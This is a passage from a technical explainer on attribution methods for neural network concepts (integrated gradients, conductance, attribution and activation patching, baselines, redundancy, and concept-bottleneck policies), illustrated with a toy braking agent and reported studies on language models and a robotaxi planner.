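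Both errors come from measuring the slope at a single point. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore average it along the straight line from the baseline to the input. They defined the method, integrated gradients, for a network's inputs, but it works for a hidden layer if F stands for the part of the network after that layer. With a′ as the baseline activations and t running from 0 to 1, the value of concept i is

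IG_i = (a_i − a′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_i (a′ + t(a − a′)) dt.

In the braking example, all three activations equal t at each point of the line, so F is max(0, 3t − 1). Every gradient is zero for the first third of the line. For the remaining two thirds, the gradients are 2 for the obstacle, 1 for the wet road and 0 for the sign. Their averages over the whole line are 4/3, 2/3 and 0, which add up to 2.

To prove that the values always add up, let g(t) = F(a′ + t(a − a′)) be the output at point t of the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

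g′(t) = Σ_i (a_i − a′_i) × ∂F/∂a_i (a′ + t(a − a′)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(a) − F(a′), on the left and the sum of the IG_i on the right. The proof works for networks with kinks, such as the one at the toy agent's threshold, provided F has a gradient at almost every point of the line.

This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it gives meaning to the size and sign of the values. Here, 4/3 means two thirds of the margin in favour of braking. Completeness also helps to check the arithmetic, since in practice one replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. With ten evenly spaced points, seven lie above the toy agent's threshold, so the values come out as 1.4 and 0.7. They add up to 2.1 instead of 2, an error of 0.1.

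### Where ablation gives different numbers

Ablating the obstacle lowers F from 2 to 0, ablating the wet road lowers it from 2 to 1, and ablating the sign changes nothing. The effects are 2, 1 and 0, with a sum of 3, the same as gradient times activation. The two methods agree here by coincidence, because ablating the obstacle brings 2a1 + a2 down to exactly 1, the threshold, so F is linear over the whole change. If the constant were −1.5, F would be 1.5 and ablating the obstacle would lower it by only 1.5, but the obstacle's gradient times activation would still be 2.

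The ablation effects add up to more than the total because they count a joint contribution twice. The obstacle alone would give an F of 1, and the wet road alone would give 0. The other unit of F appears only when both are present, so removing either concept removes it. Integrated gradients divide this unit between the two concepts, but the obstacle's resulting value of 4/3 is not the effect of any change to the obstacle alone.

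More than one way of dividing the total among the concepts satisfies completeness. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, switches the concepts on one at a time and averages each one's contribution over all possible orders. The obstacle adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it follows the wet road, while the wet road adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it follows the obstacle. The Shapley values are 3/2 for the obstacle and 1/2 for the wet road, which also add up to 2. For the function min(x1, x2) with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, but the Shapley value gives half to each input. They call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result to the other. The practical difference is the amount of computation, since exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations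 doubles with each concept added.

Interventions satisfy something like completeness only if they change the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that if the chosen activations carry all of the input's influence, replacing them with those from another input reproduces the full difference between the two outputs. Replacing only some of them can produce a larger change. Suppose a green light with a weight of −1 is also active in the toy agent, so that F is 1. Copying only the obstacle and wet-road activations into the baseline run gives an F of 2, twice the full difference.

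### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, or required properties. Besides completeness, they require that a concept F ignores get a value of zero. If only one concept differs from the baseline and the output changes, that concept must get a nonzero value (sensitivity). Two networks that compute the same function must give the same values, even if they are built differently. If an output is a weighted sum of two others, its saliency values must be the same weighted sum of theirs, so the values for a logit difference are those for one logit minus those for the other. Concepts that play interchangeable roles and have equal activations must get equal values.

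They also claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input, can meet most of these requirements. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn show in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that this claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as an activation grows. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the result by adding an axiom that no value may be negative if F never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. Many routes and averages of routes still qualify, so the axioms narrow the choice of method but leave more than one option.

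### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues take a different view of what to measure. Their internal influence is the average gradient of F with respect to a hidden unit over a set of inputs:

influence of unit i = average of ∂F/∂a_i over the chosen inputs.

For a single input, the measure is the ordinary gradient. For all images of one class, it shows which units matter to the class in general. If the inputs lie on a line from a baseline to one image, it resembles integrated gradients without the factor a_i − a′_i. Leino and colleagues derive the measure from their own axioms. One axiom requires a unit's influence in a weighted sum to be its weight. Another requires the measure to depend only on how the network behaves on the chosen inputs, because its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable.

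If the activations in the braking example rise together from 0 to 1, the average gradients are 4/3, 2/3 and 0. These equal the integrated gradients because every activation ends at 1. The two differ on a dry frame, where the wet-road activation stays at zero and F is 1. The average gradient for "wet road" is then 1/2, because a slightly wet road would have changed F over half of the path. Integrated gradients assign 0 to the absent wet road and 1 to the obstacle.

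Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. In their example, a network computes y = −x and then outputs y. For x = 1 the output is −1, but the influence of y is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, not a share of the output, and that nobody has shown why it should satisfy completeness. The positive value is right for sensitivity, since raising y would raise the output, but explaining where the −1 came from requires a negative value.

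Internal influence can still identify useful units. Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential units in one layer of an image classifier and used the reduced network to recognise a single class. For chainsaws, this raised the share of images recognised from 14% to 71%. Choosing the units by activation raised it only to 21%.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted a value for hidden units that respects completeness, so they started from integrated gradients on the network's input and followed the credit through each unit. With x as the input, x′ as the baseline input and both derivatives taken at the point x′ + t(x − x′), the conductance of hidden unit i is

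Cond_i = Σ_k (x_k − x′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_i × ∂a_i/∂x_k dt,

where k runs over the pixels. This was expensive to compute, and they limited one of their studies to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Since x_k − x′_k is the rate at which pixel k changes along the line, the chain rule turns the sum over pixels into the rate at which the unit's activation changes:

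Cond_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a_i × da_i/dt dt.

Conductance is therefore a path method on the hidden layer. Its path is the curve the activations trace as the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. To compute it, one runs the network on a series of blends of the two inputs, multiplies each unit's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous blend, and adds up the products for each unit. Each step yields the values for all units in the layer.

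The values depend on the layers before the cut, because those layers determine the route. Suppose the baseline is a black image that gradually brightens into the camera frame, and "obstacle ahead" reaches its full activation before "wet road" begins to respond. F rises by 1 during each stage, so each concept gets 1. If "wet road" reaches its full activation first, F stays at 0 until "obstacle ahead" begins to respond, so "obstacle ahead" gets 2 and "wet road" gets 0, even though the final activations and the final value of F are the same in both cases.

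Lundstrom and colleagues point out that activations on this curve can rise and fall again, and that sensitivity then no longer follows from completeness. Suppose the toy agent's frame shows a dry road, but the wet-road activation rises to 1 early in the brightening and returns to 0 at the end. The rise has no effect because it happens below the threshold. The obstacle then adds 2, and the fall in the wet-road activation subtracts 1. "Wet road" therefore gets −1, although it is inactive both in the frame and at the baseline and can never count against braking.

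| Method | Values always sum to F(a) − F(a′) | Guarantees sensitivity | For fixed a and a′, depends on layers before the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | No |
| Gradient times activation | No | No | No |
| Integrated gradients on the layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internal influence | No | Only for suitable sets of inputs | Yes, if averaged over several inputs |
| Conductance | Yes | No | Yes |
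| Single ablation | No | Yes | No |

Integrated gradients on the layer seem the better choice for the narrower question of how F turned these activations into an action, since they do not depend on how the activations arose. However, the straight line between two sets of activations may pass through combinations that no input produces. Conductance uses only activations that the network produces, but the blended images that produce them may be unlike any in its training data.

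Dhamdhere and colleagues obtained good results with conductance in an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of hidden units that detect the same pattern at different places. When they ablated the filters with the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after 3.7 ablations on average. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of 100 images. Small classifiers that they trained on five filters reached 69% accuracy when the filters were chosen by conductance, 57% with gradient times activation and 49% with internal influence. With 20 filters, the first two methods were close, at 88% and 84%. However, the effect of ablating a single filter correlated more strongly with gradient times activation (0.92) than with conductance (0.79). The researchers attribute this partly to the similarity between ablating one filter and taking a gradient.

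Even the simplified form is slow. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues needed 564 seconds to compute it with ten steps, compared with 14 seconds to multiply a single gradient by the difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT, an older method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, took 15 seconds. It satisfies completeness, but it can give different values for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

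### Choosing the baseline

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the effect of the baseline with the function x1 × x2, where both inputs are 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give each input 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), they give 0 and 1, because only the second input changes. Both results are correct, but they measure the change from different baselines.

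The same thing happens in the braking example. If the baseline is a frame with the same obstacle on a dry road, F starts at 1, the obstacle gets 0 and the wet road gets 1. This explains why the agent favours braking more strongly than it would on a dry road. If the baseline is a wet road with no obstacle, F starts at 0, the obstacle gets 2 and the wet road gets 0. "Wet road" has therefore received values of 2/3, 1 and 0 for the same frame in the same network.

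A baseline of zero suits concepts for which zero means absence, but it gives no credit to an absence that is the reason for the action. Any concept whose activation equals its baseline gets a value of zero, because the factor a_i − a′_i is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues mention an image of a blackbird with a black baseline, where the black pixels get no credit for the recognition of the bird. In a hidden layer, suppose F is the score for braking minus the score for continuing, and equals 2 minus 3 times the activation of "road clear". If the road is not clear, the activation is 0 and F is 2. With a baseline of zero, F is also 2 at the baseline, so there is no difference to attribute. If the baseline is instead the average activation, say 0.8, F is −0.4 at the baseline, and the absence of a clear road gets a value of 2.4.

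A baseline of zeros may also have no meaning for the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to the usual baseline for text, which replaces each word with a list of zeros. The paper instead uses its model's symbol for a hidden word, which already stands for missing information because the model learned to fill in hidden words. Most agents have no such symbol. For them, an average over many observations or a contrasting observation is often easier to defend than zero.

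Another option is to average the values over several baselines. They then add up to F(a) minus the average of F over those baselines. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws the baselines from the straight line. If they are spread evenly along the line in the braking example, the average of F is 2/3, so the values add up to 4/3 instead of 2: 8/9 for the obstacle and 4/9 for the wet road. The ranking is unchanged, but the values are no longer shares of the original 2.

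### Direct influence and influence through later concepts

All of these values cover every route from the chosen layer to the output. A concept with a large value may act on the logits itself, or it may activate a later concept that does. Suppose a later layer of the toy agent computes "collision risk" as c = a1 + a2, and a connection that skips this layer also carries the obstacle activation forward. Then

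F = max(0, a1 + c − 1),

which is the same function of a1 and a2 as before. On the original frame, c is 2.

To isolate a concept's direct effect, one changes the concept and holds later ones fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper on causal reasoning in general, defines this as the controlled direct effect. Ablating the obstacle lowers F by 2 if collision risk c can adjust, but by only 1 if c stays at 2, so the obstacle's direct effect is 1. The wet road has a total effect of 1 but a direct effect of 0, because it acts only through collision risk.

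Gradients can be divided in the same way. The obstacle's total gradient is 2, of which 1 comes through the skip connection and 1 through collision risk (c). Blocking the gradient at c leaves only the skip connection's part, and integrating that along the line gives 2/3, half of the obstacle's value of 4/3. The other 2/3 passes through c, as does the wet road's 2/3. Cutting the network at the later layer therefore gives collision risk a value of 4/3 and the skip connection 2/3. Adding the obstacle's value at the earlier layer to that of collision risk would count part of the credit twice.

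*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) makes this separation in a language model by changing only the value passed along one connection, so the rest of the network still receives the original value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that a unit in a language model can affect an output directly only if it is at the same position in the text as that output. The model predicts the next word at the position of the last word so far, so units at earlier words can affect that prediction only through attention, which moves information between positions.

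The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. On a dry frame with an obstacle, a1, c and F are all 1. Removing either the obstacle's direct contribution or only its contribution through c lowers F to 0, because the agent needs both to exceed the threshold. The direct, indirect and total effects are therefore all 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a general formula in which the total effect is the sum of a direct part, an indirect part and an interaction. To get the direct and indirect parts, one adds each contribution alone to the baseline run. Here both parts are 0, so the interaction is 1. Some studies define the indirect effect in a way that avoids a separate interaction term. For example, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the direct effect and counts the rest of the total, including any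 interaction, as indirect.

Following single connections can also distinguish mechanisms that look alike when one changes a whole concept. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts a component that affects the output only through a later component with one that affects the output directly, while the later component strengthens or weakens the result. Changing the earlier component alters the output in both cases, but changing only its direct connection to the output has an effect only in the second case. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the test to longer routes by giving each part of the network that reads a component its own copy of it, so an experimenter can change one copy without changing the others.

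## How far gradient estimates depart from measured effects

To check a gradient-based value, one can change the concept, rerun the network and see how far the output moves. Activation patching does this with two inputs, such as a frame with an obstacle and the same road without one. It runs the network on the first frame, replaces one concept's activation with its value from the second, and recomputes everything that follows. Let M(a) be the chosen output as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the layer fixed, and let d be the difference between the two values. The measured effect is

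M(a + d) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates this effect without the rerun, by assuming that the gradient stays the same over the whole change:

estimate = ∇M(a) · d.

If the second value is zero, d equals −a and the estimate is the negative of gradient times activation. That simpler saliency value therefore has the same errors as attribution patching.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every concept and every pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all concepts with one run on each input and one backward pass for the gradients. Needing fewer runs matters most in language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs. A small game agent with a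 few hundred units in a layer needs only a few hundred short runs per frame, so there is much less reason to estimate the effects.

### The second-order error

If M(a) = a², a = 1 and d = −1, the patch removes the concept and the true effect is 0 − 1 = −1. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × (−1) = −2, twice the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate this error from the second derivative, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. By Taylor's theorem,

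M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M · d + ½ dᵀHd + remainder,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M with respect to the patched activations. In the example H is just the number 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = +1. The corrected estimate is −1, which is exact because a square has no higher-order terms.

The full Hessian of a large component would be enormous, but the correction requires only its product with d. To get this, one computes the gradient, takes its dot product with d, and then takes the gradient of the result. Zhang and Wang found that this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone on the language model Pythia-410M.

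The same quantity gives a warning sign. Their reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the size of the original estimate:

R = |dᵀHd| / (2 |∇M · d|).

Here the score is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5, so the estimate is off by half its own size. The second-order error is small when the score is near zero and could be as large as the estimate when the score is near 1.

For a large patch, the remainder can matter more than the correction. If M(a) = a³, again with a = 1 and d = −1, the true effect is −1. The gradient gives −3 and the correction adds 3, so the estimate is 0. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version splits the patch into K equal steps and computes a new gradient and correction at the start of each. With two steps, the first gives −0.75 and the second gives 0, for a total of −0.75. This reduces the error from 1 to 0.25, consistent with their proof that the bound on the remaining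 error falls as 1/K².

This analysis assumes that M curves smoothly along the patch, which limits its use for agents whose hidden units have a sharp threshold. In the earlier braking example with F = max(0, 2a1 + a2 − 1.5), ablating the obstacle lowers F by 1.5, but the gradient estimate is 2. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold, so the correction and the reliability score are both 0, and the score wrongly suggests that the estimate is reliable. Splitting the patch into steps still helps, because the gradient drops to zero once the patch passes the threshold. With ten steps, the estimated reduction is 1.6.

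### Where the error arises and how much of it goes away

Inspecting a concept alone doesn't show whether its gradient estimate is reliable, because the error can come from curvature later in the network. Zhang and Wang compared the second derivative of a neuron's activation function, the curve applied to its weighted sum of inputs, with that of the whole network's output. The network's was 2 to 66 times as large, depending on the model, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curve produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. In the toy agent, too, the obstacle's activation enters a plain sum, and the nonlinearity comes from the threshold applied afterwards.

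They tested the correction on language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, mostly on attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The models had to complete sentences with a name, a later year or a fact. For example, the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of all measured effects.

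| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The method works well on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama but removes little of the error on facts. A single correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for it. Curvature may not explain all of the remaining error. Averaging each head's gradient over more points between the two activations, as integrated gradients do, should reduce error from curvature, but in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35.

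In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by measured effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, low enough to drop out of most accounts of how the model picks the name. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend for flagging estimates. That threshold errs toward flagging too many. In Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

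The most encouraging result for hidden concepts comes from sparse autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 and found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between the plain gradient estimates and the measured effects. The correction still cut the average error by more than 80%, though that error was already small. Such close agreement is plausible because one feature is a small part of a layer, and removing it changes the activations only slightly. Kramár and colleagues also expect gradients to work better for small components than for whole layers. However, the test covered only one small model and one task, and a high correlation can depend heavily on a few features with large effects.

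### Repairs for particular parts of the network

Kramár and colleagues looked for large effects that attribution patching misses. They use attribution patching to rank all components by estimated effect, then measure the top ones exactly. This reveals which of those estimates were inflated, but they never measure components whose estimates are near zero. They found two common reasons why a large effect can be missed this way.

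Saturated attention is one reason gradient estimates depart from measured effects. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two positions and one scores 10 higher, so its weight is 0.99995. If a patch makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5. The gradient estimate of this fall, taken at the starting point, is only about 0.0005, because a weight so close to 1 hardly changes when the scores change slightly. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the layers after them.

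The second problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If these are +10 and −9, the total is 1. A 10% error in the indirect effect changes −9 to −9.9 and the total to 0.1. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both repairs AtP*. To bound what it still misses, they patch random subsets of the remaining components. They studied rankings and did not test whether the sizes of the estimates were right.

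*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient using a method called relevance patching. The method treats some factors as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the scaling that keeps activations at a standard size. Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the activation, the method halves the gradient. It takes about as much compute as attribution patching. The paper compares both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which are its layers of ordinary hidden units, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention.

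For M(a) = a × a at a = 1, halving the gradient from 2 to 1 gives an estimate of −1 for removing the concept, which is correct. But if the patch raises a from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3, while the ordinary gradient gives 2 and the halved one gives 1. The halving rule is a good approximation for some changes, but it needs to be checked against measured effects in each new kind of network.

### Learning the errors from a few measurements

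Each exact measurement also shows how far off the estimate was. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use these errors to improve the estimates for components they have not measured. Within one prompt, they measure a small sample of components spread evenly from the smallest to the largest estimates, then add the sample's median error to every unmeasured component's estimate. If the errors in the sample are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, each of those estimates goes up by 0.02. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

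With 256 measurements per layer, this correction reduced the average error by 17 to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11 to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14 to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the results got worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects in Gemma, so the correction mainly improves the many small values, which matter when adding them up.

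The learned correction saves time on some tasks but not others. On Gemma's name task, measurement alone took 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the error down to 1% of the total effect, while the learned correction took 2.1 seconds. On a grammar task, measurement alone was faster, at 0.4 seconds against 1.3. On facts, the correction's error was 1.2%, slightly above the target.

Zhang and colleagues also learned the average estimation error for each attention head from earlier prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on new ones. For factual completion in two Qwen models, this reduced the error by 75 to 79% without any measurement on the new prompts. They estimate that, where the correction helps, it must be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much work as the initial measurements required. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure increased the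 error by 52%, probably because they had chosen the earlier measurements by the size of the estimate. The correction would be worth trying on an agent that makes thousands of similar decisions, if the estimation errors recur from one decision to the next.

### Direct contribution and necessity

An exact saliency value can also disagree with activation patching, because the two may measure different things. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studied two reward models, networks that score a language model's responses to provide the reward for its training. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The score is a weighted sum of the final activations, which are the sum of the input's representation and the outputs of all 64 blocks. A block's direct contribution to the score is therefore its output times the score's weights, apart from a final rescaling step.

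Nadaf ranked the blocks by direct contribution for one pair of responses in each of three categories. He then patched each block, replacing its output on the preferred response with its output on the other response, and ranked the blocks by the change in score. The correlation between the two rankings, averaged over the categories, was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In one example, the last three MLP blocks had the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP block changed the score by 30.31, though its direct contribution was unremarkable.

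The early blocks are easier to explain than the later ones. Nearly all of their effect passes through later blocks, just as "wet road" affected the toy agent's braking only through "collision risk". Nadaf also patched each block at every word of the response, but counted direct contributions only at the last word. Replacing the first block's output at every word is close to replacing the response itself.

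Nadaf attributes the results for the late blocks to redundancy, meaning that other paths make up for the missing contribution. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last block, because only the rescaling step follows it. The two measures may also have different baselines. A direct contribution of 5.60 is measured from zero, whereas patching compares the two responses, so a block that adds 5.60 to both responses' scores has a large direct contribution but no patching effect. Nadaf used only three pairs per model, so the exact correlations mean little, but the example still shows that a large direct contribution does not make a block necessary. The results are not evidence against attribution patching, because its gradient includes the routes through later blocks.

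### When two concepts are each enough

Suppose the toy agent's output is F = min(1, a1 + a2), where a1 is "obstacle ahead", a2 is "brake lights ahead", and both are 1. The sum is 2, so F is 1 and both gradients are zero. Ablating either concept alone leaves a sum of 1 and does not change F, but ablating both lowers F by 1. Attribution patching agrees with activation patching because both give zero for each concept, so neither identifies a reason for braking. Correcting for curvature would not change this.

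Integrated gradients assign each concept a value of one half. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), F rises until both activations reach 0.5 and is then flat, so each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The two values add up to the full output, but in this situation changing one concept never changes F by one half.

Whether the obstacle is "the cause" depends on what one wants to know. It is not a but-for cause, meaning one without which the outcome would not have happened, because the brake lights alone would have been enough. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) points out that this is true of every member of a set of separately sufficient causes. The obstacle and the brake lights together are a but-for cause, which is what matters to an engineer who wants to stop the agent from braking. Inserting the obstacle's activation into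 a run with neither concept raises F from 0 to 1, so the obstacle is sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends the everyday view that both causes play a role even though removing one changes nothing. The values of one half fit that view if they are read as dividing credit between the two causes.

Gradient estimates can overstate a concept's effect when another concept acts as a backup. Let F = max(a1, a2), with a1 = 1 and a2 = 0.8. Ablating a1 lowers F by only 0.2, because a2 takes over, and ablating a2 does not change F. The gradient is 1 for a1 and 0 for a2, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 1 for a1, five times the measured effect. The gradient seems better than ablation at identifying which concept produced this output, but it wrongly predicts what would happen without a1.

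*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that single ablations systematically miss causes of both kinds. A backup may appear only after the experimenter removes the concept it stands in for. Redundancy is common in trained networks, many of which lose little performance when engineers delete a large part of them. Ablating sets of concepts could catch these causes, but 1,000 features already form 499,500 pairs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found the problem in the part of GPT-2 that solves the name task. Patching one component at a time missed some components and overstated others, because their effects depended on the state of the rest. The paper proves that such interactions grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. Choosing two inputs that differ only in the concept of interest should therefore reduce the interactions, though it will not reveal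 a backup.

### Activations the network never produces

All of these comparisons treat activation patching as the standard, but patching may put the network in a state that no input would produce. For example, if "obstacle ahead" and "road clear" are never active together, patching "obstacle ahead" into a frame with a clear road makes both active, and the agent's response may have nothing to do with how it normally brakes.

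Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that unnatural activations are hard to avoid when replacing single activations. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but taking the first activation from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from zero and so outside the disc. With enough replacements, this happens for any natural region that is not a box aligned with the units. The researchers also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

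They do not conclude that the methods are invalid. A change in a direction that the later layers ignore does not affect claims about the output. The dangerous case is a change that activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs never activate. Suppose F = a1 + 5 × max(0, a1 + a3 − 1.5), where a1 is "obstacle" and a3 is "road clear". On natural frames a1 and a3 are never both 1, so the second term is zero and the obstacle adds 1. Patching the obstacle into a clear frame adds 3.5, of which 2.5 comes from the hidden pathway. The gradient on the clear frame is 1, so attribution patching gives the obstacle's normal contribution, while activation patching, the method it is meant to approximate, does not.

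Researchers have disagreed about how often patches succeed for the wrong reason in real networks, where nobody knows which ones do. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches had depended on them. Across 1.4 million interventions, the distance between patched activations and the nearest natural ones did not reliably show which patches used a planted pathway. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", the patches that did so tended to be closer to natural activations than the patches that worked for the right reason.

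Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each patched network, keeping every later unit within its range on natural inputs with the same output. They then measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the planted pathway pushed units outside their normal ranges, this test ranked a patch that depended on the pathway above a sound one 82 to 100% of the time (chance is 50%). When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test regained some of that accuracy.

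The risk was greatest for directions that researchers train specifically to change the output. When the more visible kind of pathway was present, 81 to 100% of these directions' successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through the pathways. Such directions can look like the best available evidence for a concept. In the study of birth years, for example, one served as the standard for judging probes.

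In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on later units outside their normal range. This suggests that ordinary patching rarely relies on abnormal activity, but the check can't detect unusual combinations of normal values. When Liu and Chen trained directions in Qwen2.5-7B while excluding those most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the successes on a task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects depended on abnormal activity in later layers.

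## Policies in which every action passes through named concepts

The methods described so far search a trained network for concepts, but they do not establish how much of the action depends on unnamed activations. An engineer can avoid this problem by building the policy around a concept bottleneck, in which the part of the network that chooses the action receives one input for each named concept and nothing else. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for networks that learn from labelled examples, and others have since adapted it to agents.

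### From observation to concepts to action

A bottleneck policy has two parts. An encoder g turns the observation x into concept activations c = g(x), and a head h turns these into logits h(c). People label a set of observations with the concepts present in each, and training reduces two errors at once:

loss = error in the action + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the labels count. Without the second term, the slots could take on any meaning.

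This makes saliency values much easier to compute, because h is small and receives everything that can influence the action. If the toy driving agent's head computes the brake logit as 2 × "obstacle ahead" + "wet road", their contributions of 2.0 and 0.8 account for the whole logit, without the residual that a sparse autoencoder leaves. Even if the head is not a weighted sum, exact Shapley values are practical to compute because the encoder runs only once. With four concepts, the head runs 16 times, once for each combination, and with 16 concepts it runs 65,536 times.

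SCoBots (Delfosse et al., 2024) are an early example of game agents that choose actions through a hierarchy of concepts about the objects in the game. People must define these concepts before training.

A bottleneck can also ruin a policy if the concepts leave out something the task requires. Pravetz's Go agent received only the number of a cluster and won 99.1% of its games, compared with 98.5% for the unrestricted version. The same procedure failed on Breakout, where the reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. The right move in Breakout depends on where the ball is heading, and according to Pravetz, the clusters grouped frames that looked alike but required opposite moves.

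### A concept layer in a self-driving car

The best-known concept bottleneck for a physical agent is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) built it for a Motional robotaxi and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which appeared in Nature in September 2026. The car's planner is a neural network that processes camera and laser data, forms an internal summary of the surroundings and outputs a path for the car to follow. CW-Net leaves the first part of the planner unchanged. It turns the internal summary into one number per concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and a new final part chooses the path from these numbers. A display shows the concepts to the person behind the wheel while the car drives.

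CW-Net was trained on 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. It also learned to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), one of its developers, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that its driving capability was within 1% of that of leading driving algorithms. The planner was an earlier, experimental version with known gaps, so there were flaws for the explanations to reveal.

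In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the researchers tested this by removing it, and the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The evidence for this explanation is the concept's activation, and it would be stronger if setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero had made the planner drive on. Even then, the concept layer could not explain why the encoder had detected a vehicle on an empty road. Tomov attributes the false detection to the planner's past training data.

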